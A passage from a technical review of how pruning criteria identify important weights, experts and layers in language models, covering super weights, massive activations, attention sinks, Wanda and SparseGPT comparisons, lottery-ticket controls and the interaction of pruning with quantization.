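y_j = Σ_k W_jk x_k

If one neuron's value x_k and one weight W_jk are both far larger than usual, their product makes up nearly all of the output y_j. Yu and colleagues therefore run a single prompt through the model, record the largest input and the largest output of every down-projection, and look for a layer where both spike. In Llama-7B this happens in the third block, at input 7,003 and output 3,968, so they identify the weight in row 3,968 and column 7,003. They set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have shrunk.

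The table gives the results for Llama-7B. For the third row, Yu and colleagues kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, including some larger than the super weight.

| Change to the model | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Perplexity, web text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2% |

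Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%. Over 500 prompts, removing the super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised the probability of a comma tenfold.

Most of the models examined have one to three super weights, but Phi-3-mini has six. All the super weights are in down-projections, mostly in early layers. The two chat models that were checked have super weights in the same positions as their base models.

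This is strong evidence that size is a poor guide to importance among the largest weights. It is weaker evidence against magnitude pruning, which would keep the super weight because it is large. Wanda's score should also protect it, since both the weight and its input are extreme. Some quantization methods protected it before anyone had identified it. Yu and colleagues found that AWQ multiplies the super weight of Llama-7B by 12 before rounding, and that SqueezeLLM stores it at full precision.

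### From the weight to an attention sink

The spike that the super weight creates persists in the residual stream, at almost the same size, through most of the model. Removing the weight shrinks the spike by 75%. To test whether this explains the collapse, Yu and colleagues removed the weight and then restored the spike in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering about 42% of the loss, but perplexity on Wikipedia text was still 721. Even this recovery may be overstated, because the reported accuracy on two of the seven tests equals the original model's to two decimal places, which would be surprising in a model that predicts text so badly.

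Such spikes, known as massive activations, occur in many language models, in a few channels and at a few tokens, usually including the first token of the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they form in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers create them, the residual stream carries them forward, and a few late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The MLPs in these models have a gate:

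MLP(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) × W_up h)

The multiplication is number by number, and SiLU is a smooth function that returns nearly zero for large negative inputs and nearly the input itself for large positive ones. If SiLU returned every input unchanged, each neuron's value would be a product of two weighted sums of h, so doubling h would quadruple the output. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B the output of a spiking channel is then roughly

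λ (s · h)²

where λ is a large constant and s is a direction that all the spiking channels nearly share. A token whose vector points along s therefore triggers all of them together. The first token does so regularly because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. The attention layer then applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which turns its vector towards s. In the seven models they tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first.

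Normalization then makes the vectors that later attention layers receive from tokens with massive activations nearly identical. Before each layer, the model divides a token's vector by its root mean square, so a vector with the values 1,000, 800, 3 and −2 becomes about 1.56, 1.25, 0.005 and −0.003. Another token with 1,000, 800, −5 and 4 ends up almost the same, because the two large values dwarf the rest. Many heads learn to direct much of their attention to such tokens whatever the text is about, and researchers call these tokens attention sinks. A head's attention must sum to 1 across the tokens, and a sink gives it a default place to put attention it doesn't need elsewhere.

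Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute parts of this account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They checked the assumption that SiLU leaves its input unchanged and found that it roughly held in only one of six models. They argue that a single channel of the MLP's input sets off the spike, which in Llama-3.2-1B is channel 894. In one example, this channel had a value of 8.8 at the first token, while every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the MLP random numbers, the output spiked if they moved the largest number into channel 894, but not if they moved it into either of two other channels.

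They show that as the value x in one channel grows and the others stay fixed, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. For channel 894, almost all of that vector comes from one neuron and its column of the down-projection. So both groups find that the output grows with the square of the input and passes through a few large weights in the down-projection. They disagree about what triggers this growth, though a direction s that lies mostly along one channel would fit both descriptions.

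Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, add that the normalization before the MLP helps create the spike. This normalization multiplies each channel by a learned factor, and in the layer of Qwen3-4B where the spike forms, these factors enlarge the first token much more than the others. Mao and colleagues measured channel 894 after this step, so the two findings are compatible.

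Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether a language model needs massive activations at all by training models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. With the usual normalization, perplexity was 10.1 and the largest activation was 3,818. Adding a second normalization at the end of each block reduced the largest activation to 520 and perplexity to 9.8, while attention sinks stayed about as common. Replacing normalization with a function that squashes each number separately reduced the largest activation to 153 and perplexity to 10.0, but attention sinks became more common.

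Models can therefore learn to predict text just as well without such large spikes. The collapse of Llama-7B shows that this trained network depends on its super weight, but it doesn't show that every good language model must do what that weight does. Ablation effects always have this limit because they measure what a network relies on, which may be an accident of its design.

### Searching for super weights by size

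Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the ablation in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). In five models they removed weights at positions they attribute to Yu and colleagues, and all five models collapsed. In OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the larger OLMo-7B, perplexity rose by a larger factor, from 9.59 to 42,024, but ARC-Easy accuracy only fell from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can still answer these questions when it can no longer write a sentence, because it only has to score the right option above three others.

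Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights in the down-projections of five other models. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2% in each model, and accuracy barely changed. They conclude that the damage from removing super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs", but the experiment doesn't support this because they searched these models by magnitude alone and never looked for activation spikes. Yu and colleagues had already shown that thousands of the largest weights in Llama-7B are dispensable, so a search by magnitude could easily miss a super weight. The result does show that magnitude is not enough to find one. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B did no harm, even though they are about 1.2, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

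One of the five is Llama-3.2-1B, in which Mao and colleagues traced massive activations to one neuron in the second block. The largest weights in that neuron's column of the down-projection are obvious candidates for a super weight, and setting them to zero would be a quick test.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether the search depends on the prompt by running 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B. The same nine positions produced the largest spikes in every passage. This supports using a single prompt, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for that model. A consistent spike therefore identifies a candidate, and only removing the weight can show whether the model depends on it.

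In the same paper, Subramanian and colleagues tested whether important weights are good ones to train. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, training only 100 to 8,192 "super weights" and freezing the rest. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25% at every setting. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projections, accuracy rose to 64.2%, but they ran this control only once.

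It's unclear which weights the first group contained, because the paper describes them as chosen by magnitude in its account of the method but by activation spikes in its discussion of limitations. Since Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model, most of a group of 8,192 must be other weights, probably just large ones. A smaller learning rate might have avoided the collapse, since the experiment used the same rate throughout and its optimizer, AdamW, moves each weight by a roughly similar amount per step, however sensitive the weight is. The experiment still shows that weights a model can't lose may be a bad choice for fine-tuning.

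### Super experts

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, looked for individual experts that such a model can't do without. They recorded the largest output of every expert's down-projection. They counted an expert as a super expert if this value was in the top 0.5%, exceeded a tenth of the largest value in the model, and occurred in a layer where massive activations form.

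| Model | Experts removed | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.7 to 59.9 | 70.2% to 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.3 to 10.8 | 60.3% to 43.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.8 to 6.2 | 67.8% to 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.3 to 5.2 | 75.6% to 1.8% |

Su and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random experts, either from the whole model or from the same layers as the super experts. Both controls changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The second is more useful because it rules out the possibility that removing any experts from those layers would cause a large drop in accuracy.

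Of the four models, DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest rise in perplexity but by far the largest fall in accuracy. The other three answered mostly short questions, while DeepSeek-R1 had to solve competition mathematics, science and programming problems with long chains of reasoning. When Su and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B similar problems, its average also fell almost to zero, from 69.4% to 4.0%. On one set of mathematics problems, the damaged models repeated themselves in nearly every answer until they reached the length limit. Perplexity measures each prediction given correct preceding text, so it doesn't capture errors that build up when a model continues from its own output.

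The mechanism resembles the one in ordinary models but is spread over more layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in each of three early layers adds to the massive activation. Removing all three eliminated the activation and reduced later tokens' attention to the first token by roughly 90%. These removals don't show how much of the damage comes from losing the attention sinks rather than the experts' other functions.

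The router sends the first token to the super experts, giving them unusually high scores, but treats them much like any other expert for the rest of the text. A criterion based on how often the router selects an expert could therefore rank a super expert low, even though removing that expert makes the model fail.

An expert contains millions of weights, so removing a whole expert doesn't reveal whether a single weight is responsible. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on Ceramic's company blog, Wesel (2025) applied the spike search to several mixture-of-experts models. He found candidate weights in all of them, but only the Qwen3 model stopped writing coherently when he removed them. Its candidates lay in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. This evidence is thin, because Wesel generated the sample answers with a setting that makes the output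 unusually random. He used that setting because the damaged model often ended its answer at once at normal settings. The best-supported conclusion is that all four models in the table depend on a few experts, and at least one of them may depend on a few weights within those experts.

### Weights with large weight-times-gradient scores

Super weights come from a search for spikes. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, started from a score instead:

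WAG_i = −w_i g_i

This is the classical weight-times-gradient score with its sign kept. Datta and colleagues acknowledge the connection. They add theorems about proportional changes and an ablation experiment on large language models.

The theorems show that the score measures how sensitive the loss is to a small percentage change in a weight. For instance, if w × g is 3, increasing the weight by 1% raises the loss by about 0.03. But deleting the weight is a change of −100%, so the theorems don't guarantee anything about the effect of deletion.

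Datta and colleagues set the weights with the highest scores to zero, and separately those with the lowest scores. They tested three models on two sets of programming tasks, one set of arithmetic problems and one commonsense test. In LLaMA3.2-3B, removing about 1,500 of the highest-scoring weights, or one in two million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of these tasks. Removing the same number of weights chosen by magnitude alone or by gradient alone did much less damage. Removing 8,000 weights from Qwen3-4B made it repeat a name from the question over and over.

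Removing the weights with the highest scores destroyed the model, as did removing those with the lowest, negative scores, even though a high score predicts that deletion will raise the loss and a negative score predicts that it will lower it. The score was therefore good at identifying sensitive weights but poor at predicting the effect of deleting them, at least when thousands were deleted together. This is a further reason to rank weights by the absolute value of the score, as most pruning methods do.

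Most of the selected weights lay in the last layers, while most super weights lie in early ones, so the two searches seem to find different weights. That is plausible, because the slope of the loss at a weight's current value can be close to zero even if deleting the weight would severely damage the model. Computing the score for the known super weights would show how much the two lists overlap.

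Like the work on super weights, this experiment tests only the weights that stand out. It doesn't show whether the score separates harmless weights from slightly useful ones, which is the distinction that matters when an engineer wants to remove half of a model's weights.

### Layers that barely change their input

Whole layers are few enough to ablate one by one. The usual cheap score for a transformer block is based on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If x is a token's vector before the block and y is its vector after it, then

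score = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

averaged over the tokens in the calibration data. The reasoning is that a block that hardly turns the vector can't be doing much.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. They removed each of the 28 middle blocks in turn and measured accuracy on ten datasets. If the score were a perfect guide, its correlation with the change in accuracy would be −1, since removing a higher-scoring block should lower accuracy more. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. They also report that the score gave a block the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Exact ranks are hard to match with 28 blocks, since a random order would be wrong about 96% of the time, and many of the errors were small. They counted 53.6% of cases as serious errors.

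The scores fail most clearly on layer 16 of OLMo. This layer has one of the lower scores, so a pruning method would probably remove it early. But removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets, and accuracy fell to chance level on the harder version of the ARC science questions.

Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that there is no lower limit to the score of an essential layer. For any dataset without repeated inputs and any positive number ε, however small, there is a transformer that answers every question correctly and has these two properties:

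- One of its middle layers has a score of exactly ε, and every other layer scores higher.
- Removing that layer makes every answer wrong.

The proof builds such a network by having the essential layer make a tiny change that later layers amplify, while the other layers make large changes that don't affect the answer. For example, suppose the residual stream holds three numbers, starting at (1, 0, 0), and the right answer to a question is "yes".

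1. Layer A adds 0.01 to the second number. Its score is about 0.00005.
2. Layer B adds 1 to the third number, which plays no part in the answer. Its score is about 0.29.
3. Layer C multiplies the second number by 1,000, which makes it 10.
4. The output step answers "yes" if the second number is above 5.

A method that uses the cosine score would remove layer A first and keep layer B. But removing A leaves the second number at zero and makes the answer wrong, while removing B changes nothing.

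The theorem proves only that such networks can exist, and someone could build a similar counterexample for many scores computed from one layer alone. The correlations and the OLMo case show that the problem arises in trained models. They also fit Jing and colleagues' finding that small disturbances can grow as they pass through later blocks.

The mismatch arises partly because the effect of removing a block depends on the task, while the cosine scores of OLMo and Mistral look much the same on every dataset. Removing block 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on mathematics problems and about 1% on programming problems. Removing block 23 of Mistral improved its accuracy on mathematics by about 25% and reduced it on programming by about 6%. A single ranking of blocks by cosine score could not have predicted the effects on both tasks.

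Hinostroza and colleagues propose using the measured loss of accuracy as the score. For each of eight tests, they used that test's training questions to choose which layers to remove, cutting 25% of LLaMA-3-8B. The pruned models averaged 67.5%, compared with 59.5% for the cosine score and 70.0% for the original model. The method took 4.6 hours on average, while the cosine score took about nine minutes. Its accuracy also depends on the data used for scoring. When they measured accuracy on general web text and used one pruned model for all eight tests, the average fell to 50.2%, below the roughly 60% that the cosine score achieved with any calibration data.

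### Single and joint removals

Most of these measurements concern the removal of one part from an otherwise intact network. Pruning removes many parts, and removing them together can harm the network even when removing any one of them alone does not.

Molchanov and colleagues tested how well the exact effects of removing single filters can guide a series of deletions. They measured the effect of removing each filter in the bird classifier once, then deleted filters in that order without retraining or measuring again. One run began with the filters whose removal had lowered the loss most, and the other with those whose removal had changed it least in either direction. The first order gave lower accuracy, even though each early deletion had been an improvement when tested alone. The scores had no approximation error on the images used to measure them. They failed because they were measured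 on the intact network and no longer applied after the first few deletions changed it.

By contrast, Yu and colleagues removed 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B together and showed that they are nearly dispensable as a group. Testing each weight alone would not have established that, even if all 7,000 effects had been small.

Hinostroza and colleagues also found that removing one layer could make another more or less important. They therefore remove the least important layer, measure the remaining ones again, and repeat. Removing eight layers from a 32-layer model this way takes 228 measurements, while testing every set of eight would take about 10.5 million. The step-by-step method can miss the best set because it does not remove a layer that seems important on its own, even if removing it together with another layer would do little harm.

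## Controlled comparisons of criteria on whole models

Compression removes or rounds millions of weights together, and engineers mainly want to know how good the resulting model is. The usual way to compare criteria is to prune several copies of one model to the same sparsity, each by a different criterion, and measure perplexity or accuracy. Another copy, with weights deleted at random, serves as a control.

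A comparison isolates the effect of the criterion only if everything else stays the same, including the calibration data, any compensation or retraining, and the number of weights removed from each layer, row or column. Published comparisons often vary two or three of these at once.

### Magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT

Sun and colleagues compared the three methods in 2023. They used the same sparsity in every layer and gave Wanda and SparseGPT the same 128 calibration passages. Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues ran Wanda and SparseGPT on newer models in *OPTIMA* (2025). The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, with the two older models on the left. In the newer models, the 2:4 pattern covers only the MLPs, because extending it to the attention layers reduced performance to near chance with every method.

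| | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-2-70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.68 | 3.12 | 5.84 | 7.81 |
| 50%, magnitude | 17.29 | 4.98 | – | – |
| 50%, Wanda | 7.26 | 3.98 | 9.64 | 12.92 |
| 50%, SparseGPT | 7.22 | 3.98 | 9.30 | 12.32 |
| 2:4, magnitude | 42.13 | 6.33 | – | – |
| 2:4, Wanda | 11.53 | 5.16 | 13.54 | 18.51 |
| 2:4, SparseGPT | 11.00 | 5.40 | 12.37 | 16.19 |
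| 70%, Wanda | 84.50 | – | – | – |
| 70%, Wanda with compensation | 29.65 | – | – | – |

Magnitude pruning is far behind on the small model and much less so on the large one. On the older models, Wanda and SparseGPT tie at 50% sparsity, but under the 2:4 pattern SparseGPT is ahead on the smaller models and Wanda is ahead on LLaMA-2-70B. On the newer models, SparseGPT has a small lead throughout. Llama 3.1 8B pruned to 50% sparsity averaged 57.0% on six tests with SparseGPT and 55.7% with Wanda, compared with 63.9% for the unpruned model.

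Magnitude pruning can fail even on large models. On OPT-175B, Frantar and Alistarh found that it preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%, while SparseGPT reached 60%. Results on newer small models are also poor. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026) removed the smallest half of the weights from four models with 2.7 to 7 billion weights. Perplexity rose from 20.7 to 55.8 in Phi-2, from 26.7 to 148 in Qwen3-4B, from 11.8 to 921 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 18.5 to 1,108 in Nemotron-Mini-4B. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of the other two groups, who used a longer context.

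### Score, budget and compensation

Wanda differs from ordinary magnitude pruning in both its score and its equal budget for every row. Sun and colleagues separated the two on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, leaving the surviving weights unadjusted. These are the perplexities:

| Score | Budget per matrix | Budget per row | Budget per column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 13.41 | 8.86 |
| SparseGPT's score | 7.91 | 7.41 | 8.86 |
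| Wanda's score | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

The table's last column has a single value because all the weights in a column of the weight matrix multiply the same input, so all three scores rank them by magnitude. Making each column keep half its weights closes 84% of the gap between ordinary magnitude pruning, which ignores the inputs, and Wanda. Much of magnitude pruning's failure on this model therefore seems to come from cutting some columns too heavily, probably including columns with very large inputs.

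Compensation, which SparseGPT uses and Wanda doesn't, is the other confounder. OPTIMA takes another method's mask of kept and deleted weights and solves for the surviving weights that minimise the layer reconstruction error. Mozaffari and colleagues applied it to masks from Wanda, SparseGPT and Thanos, a more recent relative of SparseGPT. On Llama 3.2 3B at 50% sparsity, the three original methods averaged 50.0%, 50.2% and 50.8%. With OPTIMA's weights, all three masks averaged 51.4%. On the other four models, the gap between the best and worst masks with OPTIMA's weights was 0.3 to 1.7 points. At 50% sparsity, the choice between these three masks therefore matters little when the compensation is the same.

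Adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for pruning matters more at high sparsity. In Sun and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-7B, this adjustment made no useful difference after Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity, but it cut perplexity by almost two thirds at 70%.

Which method does better can also depend on the measure. On Llama 3.2 1B with Wanda's 2:4 mask, OPTIMA raised perplexity from 30.4 to 48.2 but also raised average accuracy from 38.1% to 41.3%. Mozaffari and colleagues report the reverse on Gemma 3 1B, where perplexity fell from 60.7 to 23.25 and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The Gemma result is less certain because the same row also lists 23.25 as the model's score on one of the tests, which looks like a copying error.

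### Calibration data

How much calibration text a method needs depends on what it estimates. Sun and colleagues varied the amount from 1 to 256 passages and found Wanda much less sensitive than SparseGPT when there were few. With a single passage, Wanda's perplexity on LLaMA-7B was 7.66, compared with 7.26 for the usual 128. Wanda estimates only one number per input, whereas SparseGPT inverts a matrix with an entry for every pair of inputs. One passage of 2,048 tokens can't determine that matrix for a layer with 4,096 inputs. Frantar and Alistarh found that the number of samples should be a small multiple of the layer's width.

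The kind of calibration text can matter much more than the amount. In arithmetic tests by Wang, Diao and colleagues, calibrating structured Wanda on worked problems instead of web text improved results far more than replacing Wanda with their whole-model criterion did. A comparison of criteria on one calibration set may therefore not hold on another, particularly if the test is a narrow task.

### Lottery tickets and shuffled masks

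In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that could have been trained alone to about the same accuracy. To find one, they train the full network, prune it by magnitude, reset the surviving weights to their initial random values, and train again. If the pruned network does well, pruning appears to have kept connections that were well placed from the start.

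*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested this interpretation on lottery tickets and on SNIP and GraSP, two methods that prune before training. The tests used two image classifiers, ResNet32 and VGG19, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

"Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods" (Su et al., 2020) tested SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets in two ways. The first test gave the pruning step images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned network on the real data. The second kept the real data but shuffled the mask at random within each layer before training. Neither change reduced the final accuracy. This is understandable for SNIP and GraSP, since no connection in an untrained network has a function yet. It is more surprising for lottery tickets, because their masks come from a trained network.

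Shuffling a pruning mask within each layer is a stricter control than deleting weights at random across the network. *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021) gives the example of a mask that removes 20% of the first layer and 30% of the second. The shuffled mask still removes 20% and 30%, whereas random deletion across the network removes about the same share of both layers. A criterion can therefore beat random deletion just by removing a suitable share of each layer.

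Su, Chen and colleagues then left out the criterion altogether. They chose how many weights to keep in each layer by a simple formula and picked the weights at random. These are the accuracies of VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where the full network reached 93.7%:

| Method | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| SNIP | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| GraSP | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| Random weights, chosen layer budgets | 93.8% | 93.4% |

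For these methods, accuracy depended on how many weights each layer kept, not on which ones. But a method that resumed training from partly trained weights lost accuracy when Su, Chen and colleagues shuffled its mask. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports the same for a newer search method on ResNet-20, with the largest losses at high sparsity. Connections seem to stop being interchangeable once training has given them different functions.

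The result also doesn't explain the differences between criteria in language models. Sun and colleagues gave every layer the same sparsity, so Wanda's advantage over magnitude can't come from better layer budgets, although rows and columns played a large part. Their main tables include no random control. Shuffling a Wanda mask within each row and measuring perplexity without retraining would take little compute and show how much the choice of individual weights contributes.

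### Layer collapse

Ranking all the weights in a network together can distribute the surviving weights very badly across layers, as in the layer collapse that Tanaka and colleagues observed with SNIP. Suppose a network has two layers, one with 100 weights and the other with 10,000, and both have the same total score, spread equally over their weights. Each weight in the small layer then scores 100 times higher. At 95% sparsity, 505 weights survive, including all 100 in the small layer and 405 in the large one. At 99%, only one survives in the large layer. Slightly above 99%, the remaining 90 or so weights are all in the small layer, so no signal can pass through the network. A better distribution of the same 90 weights would keep it connected.

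Magnitude has a similar bias because the standard ways of initialising a network give wider layers smaller weights. In Su, Chen and colleagues' comparison, with 98% of VGG19 removed, the lottery tickets scored exactly 10% on CIFAR-10 in every run, the accuracy of random guessing, while GraSP still reached 91.9%. Collapse would explain the tickets' score. SNIP averaged 81.4% with a standard deviation of 18 points, as one would expect if only some runs collapsed.

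Such failures are weak evidence about whether the deleted weights were individually important, because keeping a minimum number of weights in each layer prevents them without changing the score.

### Large cuts

A criterion can also fail because it ranks weights by the effect of deleting each one alone. In *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, Evci (2018) individually deleted each of the 200 first-layer weights in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and measured the loss. Throughout training, about 35% of these deletions lowered the loss.

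Deleting the best two of these weights together lowered the loss further. Deleting the best ten helped early in training, but after about 1,000 steps it usually raised the loss, sometimes by more than deleting ten at random. The individual effects were measured exactly on the validation images, so the increase came from interactions between the weights.

Evci then deleted 160 of the 200 weights, using several scores to choose which ones. Ranking by the absolute value of the effect worked better than ranking by the signed effect. His explanation is that a weight with almost no effect in either direction often feeds a neuron whose output the network barely uses, so its effect stays small whatever else is deleted. Magnitude usually did best and was the most stable score, ahead of the first-order and second-order scores and even the exact effects.

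This is weaker evidence against second-order methods in general. Evci's second-order score for each weight adds up its interactions with every other weight in the network, as though all of them were about to be deleted, but most of those outside the first layer stay. Still, the result fits Laurent and colleagues' finding that gradient-based scores beat magnitude when pruning goes in small steps, with scores recomputed after each step.

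### Choosing blocks in pairs

Transformer blocks are few enough that a method can include their interactions when it chooses what to remove. Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, work mainly at the company Multiverse Computing. They multiply each block's contribution to the residual stream by a number that is 1 in the original model and 0 once the block is gone. They then look for the set of M blocks that minimises

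Σ_i Σ_j H_ij x_i x_j

where x_i is 1 if block i goes and 0 if it stays. The diagonal entries of H score the blocks separately, and the off-diagonal entries score the pairs. The first-order term is missing because including it made the results worse.

Jansen and colleagues estimate H_ij without removing any pairs of blocks. They average g_i × g_j over calibration texts, where g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to block i's multiplier. The sum above then equals the average of (Σ g_i)² over the texts, where Σ runs over the removed blocks. So the method looks for blocks whose predicted effects cancel on each text.

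Suppose the slopes on two texts are 0.3 and −0.2 for block A, −0.3 and 0.2 for block B, and 0.1 and 0.1 for block C. Individually, C has the lowest score, 0.01, while A and B each score 0.065. But as pairs, A and B score 0 and A and C score 0.085, so if the method has to remove two blocks, it removes A and B and keeps C.

There are 29 billion ways to remove 8 of the 80 blocks in Llama-3.3-70B, and checking them took about two days. There are about 10^23 ways to remove 40 blocks, so Jansen and colleagues used a heuristic search that takes seconds. They compared the result with the cosine score, which rates each block separately. The tests below are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.

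| Blocks removed | MMLU, pairs | MMLU, cosine | HellaSwag, pairs | HellaSwag, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2% | 82.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 81.8% | 81.8% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| 16 | 80.7% | 81.5% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| 24 | 79.5% | 80.9% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| 32 | 76.6% | 59.3% | 39.0% | 48.0% |
| 40 | 76.9% | 54.0% | 34.9% | 28.1% |

The pair method is clearly ahead on both tests only when half the blocks are removed. With 24 removed, it is behind on both. One reason may be that 8 blocks form 28 pairs and 40 blocks form 780, so interactions between blocks matter more when more are removed. Removing layers from the deep end of a model, which requires no measurement, works almost as well as searching for the best layers to remove by similarity, according to IAIFI, a US institute for AI and fundamental physics.

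Results for Nemotron-3-Nano, a mixture-of-experts model with 52 layers, suggest that interactions between layers can also be small. Jansen and colleagues separately removed three pairs of layers: 8 and 45, 8 and 38, and 38 and 45. The model's score on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 89.3% to 86.3%, 63.3% and 61.1%, respectively. If removing each layer lowered the score by a fixed amount, removing all three should lower it by half the sum of these falls, to about 61%. The measured score was 62.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same calculation predicts about 65%, and the model scored 65.1%. This is only one trio of layers, but it shows why additivity should be tested in each case.

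### Retraining

Many engineers retrain a model after pruning it, and this narrows the differences between methods. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B after pruning half its weights with Wanda. Perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98 when the removed weights could be anywhere, and from 11.53 to 7.02 under the 2:4 pattern, which removes two of every four consecutive weights. The gap between the two patterns shrank from 4.3 to 1.0.

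Jansen and colleagues found something similar when they removed 8 of the 32 blocks in Llama-3.1-8B by four different methods. Before retraining, MMLU accuracy ranged from 24% to 65%. After about a day of retraining on four GPUs, it ranged from 45% to 65%. With 16 blocks removed, retraining also changed which set of blocks was best. The set that their formula ranked 18th did better on all six tests than the one it ranked first.

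Removing half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by magnitude raised its perplexity from 11.8 to 921. Nema and colleagues trained the pruned model with LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains small added matrices, here about 0.1% of its size. After 200 steps on 256 passages of at most 128 tokens, perplexity fell to 24.3, still about twice the original. About 33,000 tokens of text are far too few to teach a model English from scratch, so most of what the model needed to predict text must have survived in the remaining weights, and the deletions had disrupted its use. A huge rise in perplexity is therefore poor evidence that the deleted weights stored what the model seems to have lost.

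### Pruning combined with quantization

Engineers often prune and quantize the same model. *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* points out that most studies of such combinations assumed the methods don't interact or didn't address which to apply first. *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026) proves that a related combination, quantization with low-rank decomposition (replacing a matrix with the product of two smaller ones), introduces additional error.

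Bouriel (2026), in *When compression techniques don’t just add up*, measured the interaction directly in small language models:

I = hybrid − pruned − quantized + original

Each term is a test score, and I is zero if the losses from pruning and quantization add up. If the original model scores 40, the pruned one 35 and the quantized one 38, additive losses would give the hybrid a score of 33, so a hybrid that scores 15 has an interaction of −18. On Falcon3-1B, the interaction was about −16 to −20 on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it was positive, at about +7 for Falcon3-1B and +12 to +14 for LLaMA-3.2-1B.

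Bouriel suggests that moderate hybrid compression might help where factual reliability matters, but a model can also score higher on a test of reliability because it has forgotten a misconception or picks answers almost at random. He was surprised that the interactions peaked at 20–30% sparsity and faded at 50%. The formula may explain this. If pruning alone lowers the score to 2, adding quantization can lower it by at most 2 more points. If the uncompressed model scores 40, quantization alone gives 38 and the hybrid scores 0, the interaction is 0 − 2 − 38 + 40 = 0.

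Studies disagree on how much the order of pruning and quantization matters. Bouriel found that it changed results by only a point or two. Nema and colleagues found that pruning a model already rounded to NF4, a four-bit format, destroyed it in all 16 combinations they tried, while pruning first gave a perplexity of about 20. They attribute this to four-bit weights containing too little information to survive pruning. That doesn't fit their other results, in which models rounded to eight bits and then pruned by half had perplexities of 22 to 31, far better than the 56 to 1,108 of unrounded models pruned by half. Rounding can't have added information, so a likelier cause is that the pruning software may have set stored codes to zero instead of the weights they represent. In NF4, code 0 stands for the most negative value on the grid, so this would turn small weights into large negative ones.

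Model size probably matters too. Frantar and Alistarh combined 50% sparsity with four-bit weights in OPT-175B and found a negligible rise in perplexity. By contrast, Zhou, Kurz and Zhao's *Revisiting Pruning vs Quantization for Small Language Models* found that quantization alone consistently preserved more performance than pruning alone in six models with 0.5 to 3.8 billion weights. The strong interactions that Bouriel measured may be typical of small models, which have less redundancy.

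### A removable set instead of a true score

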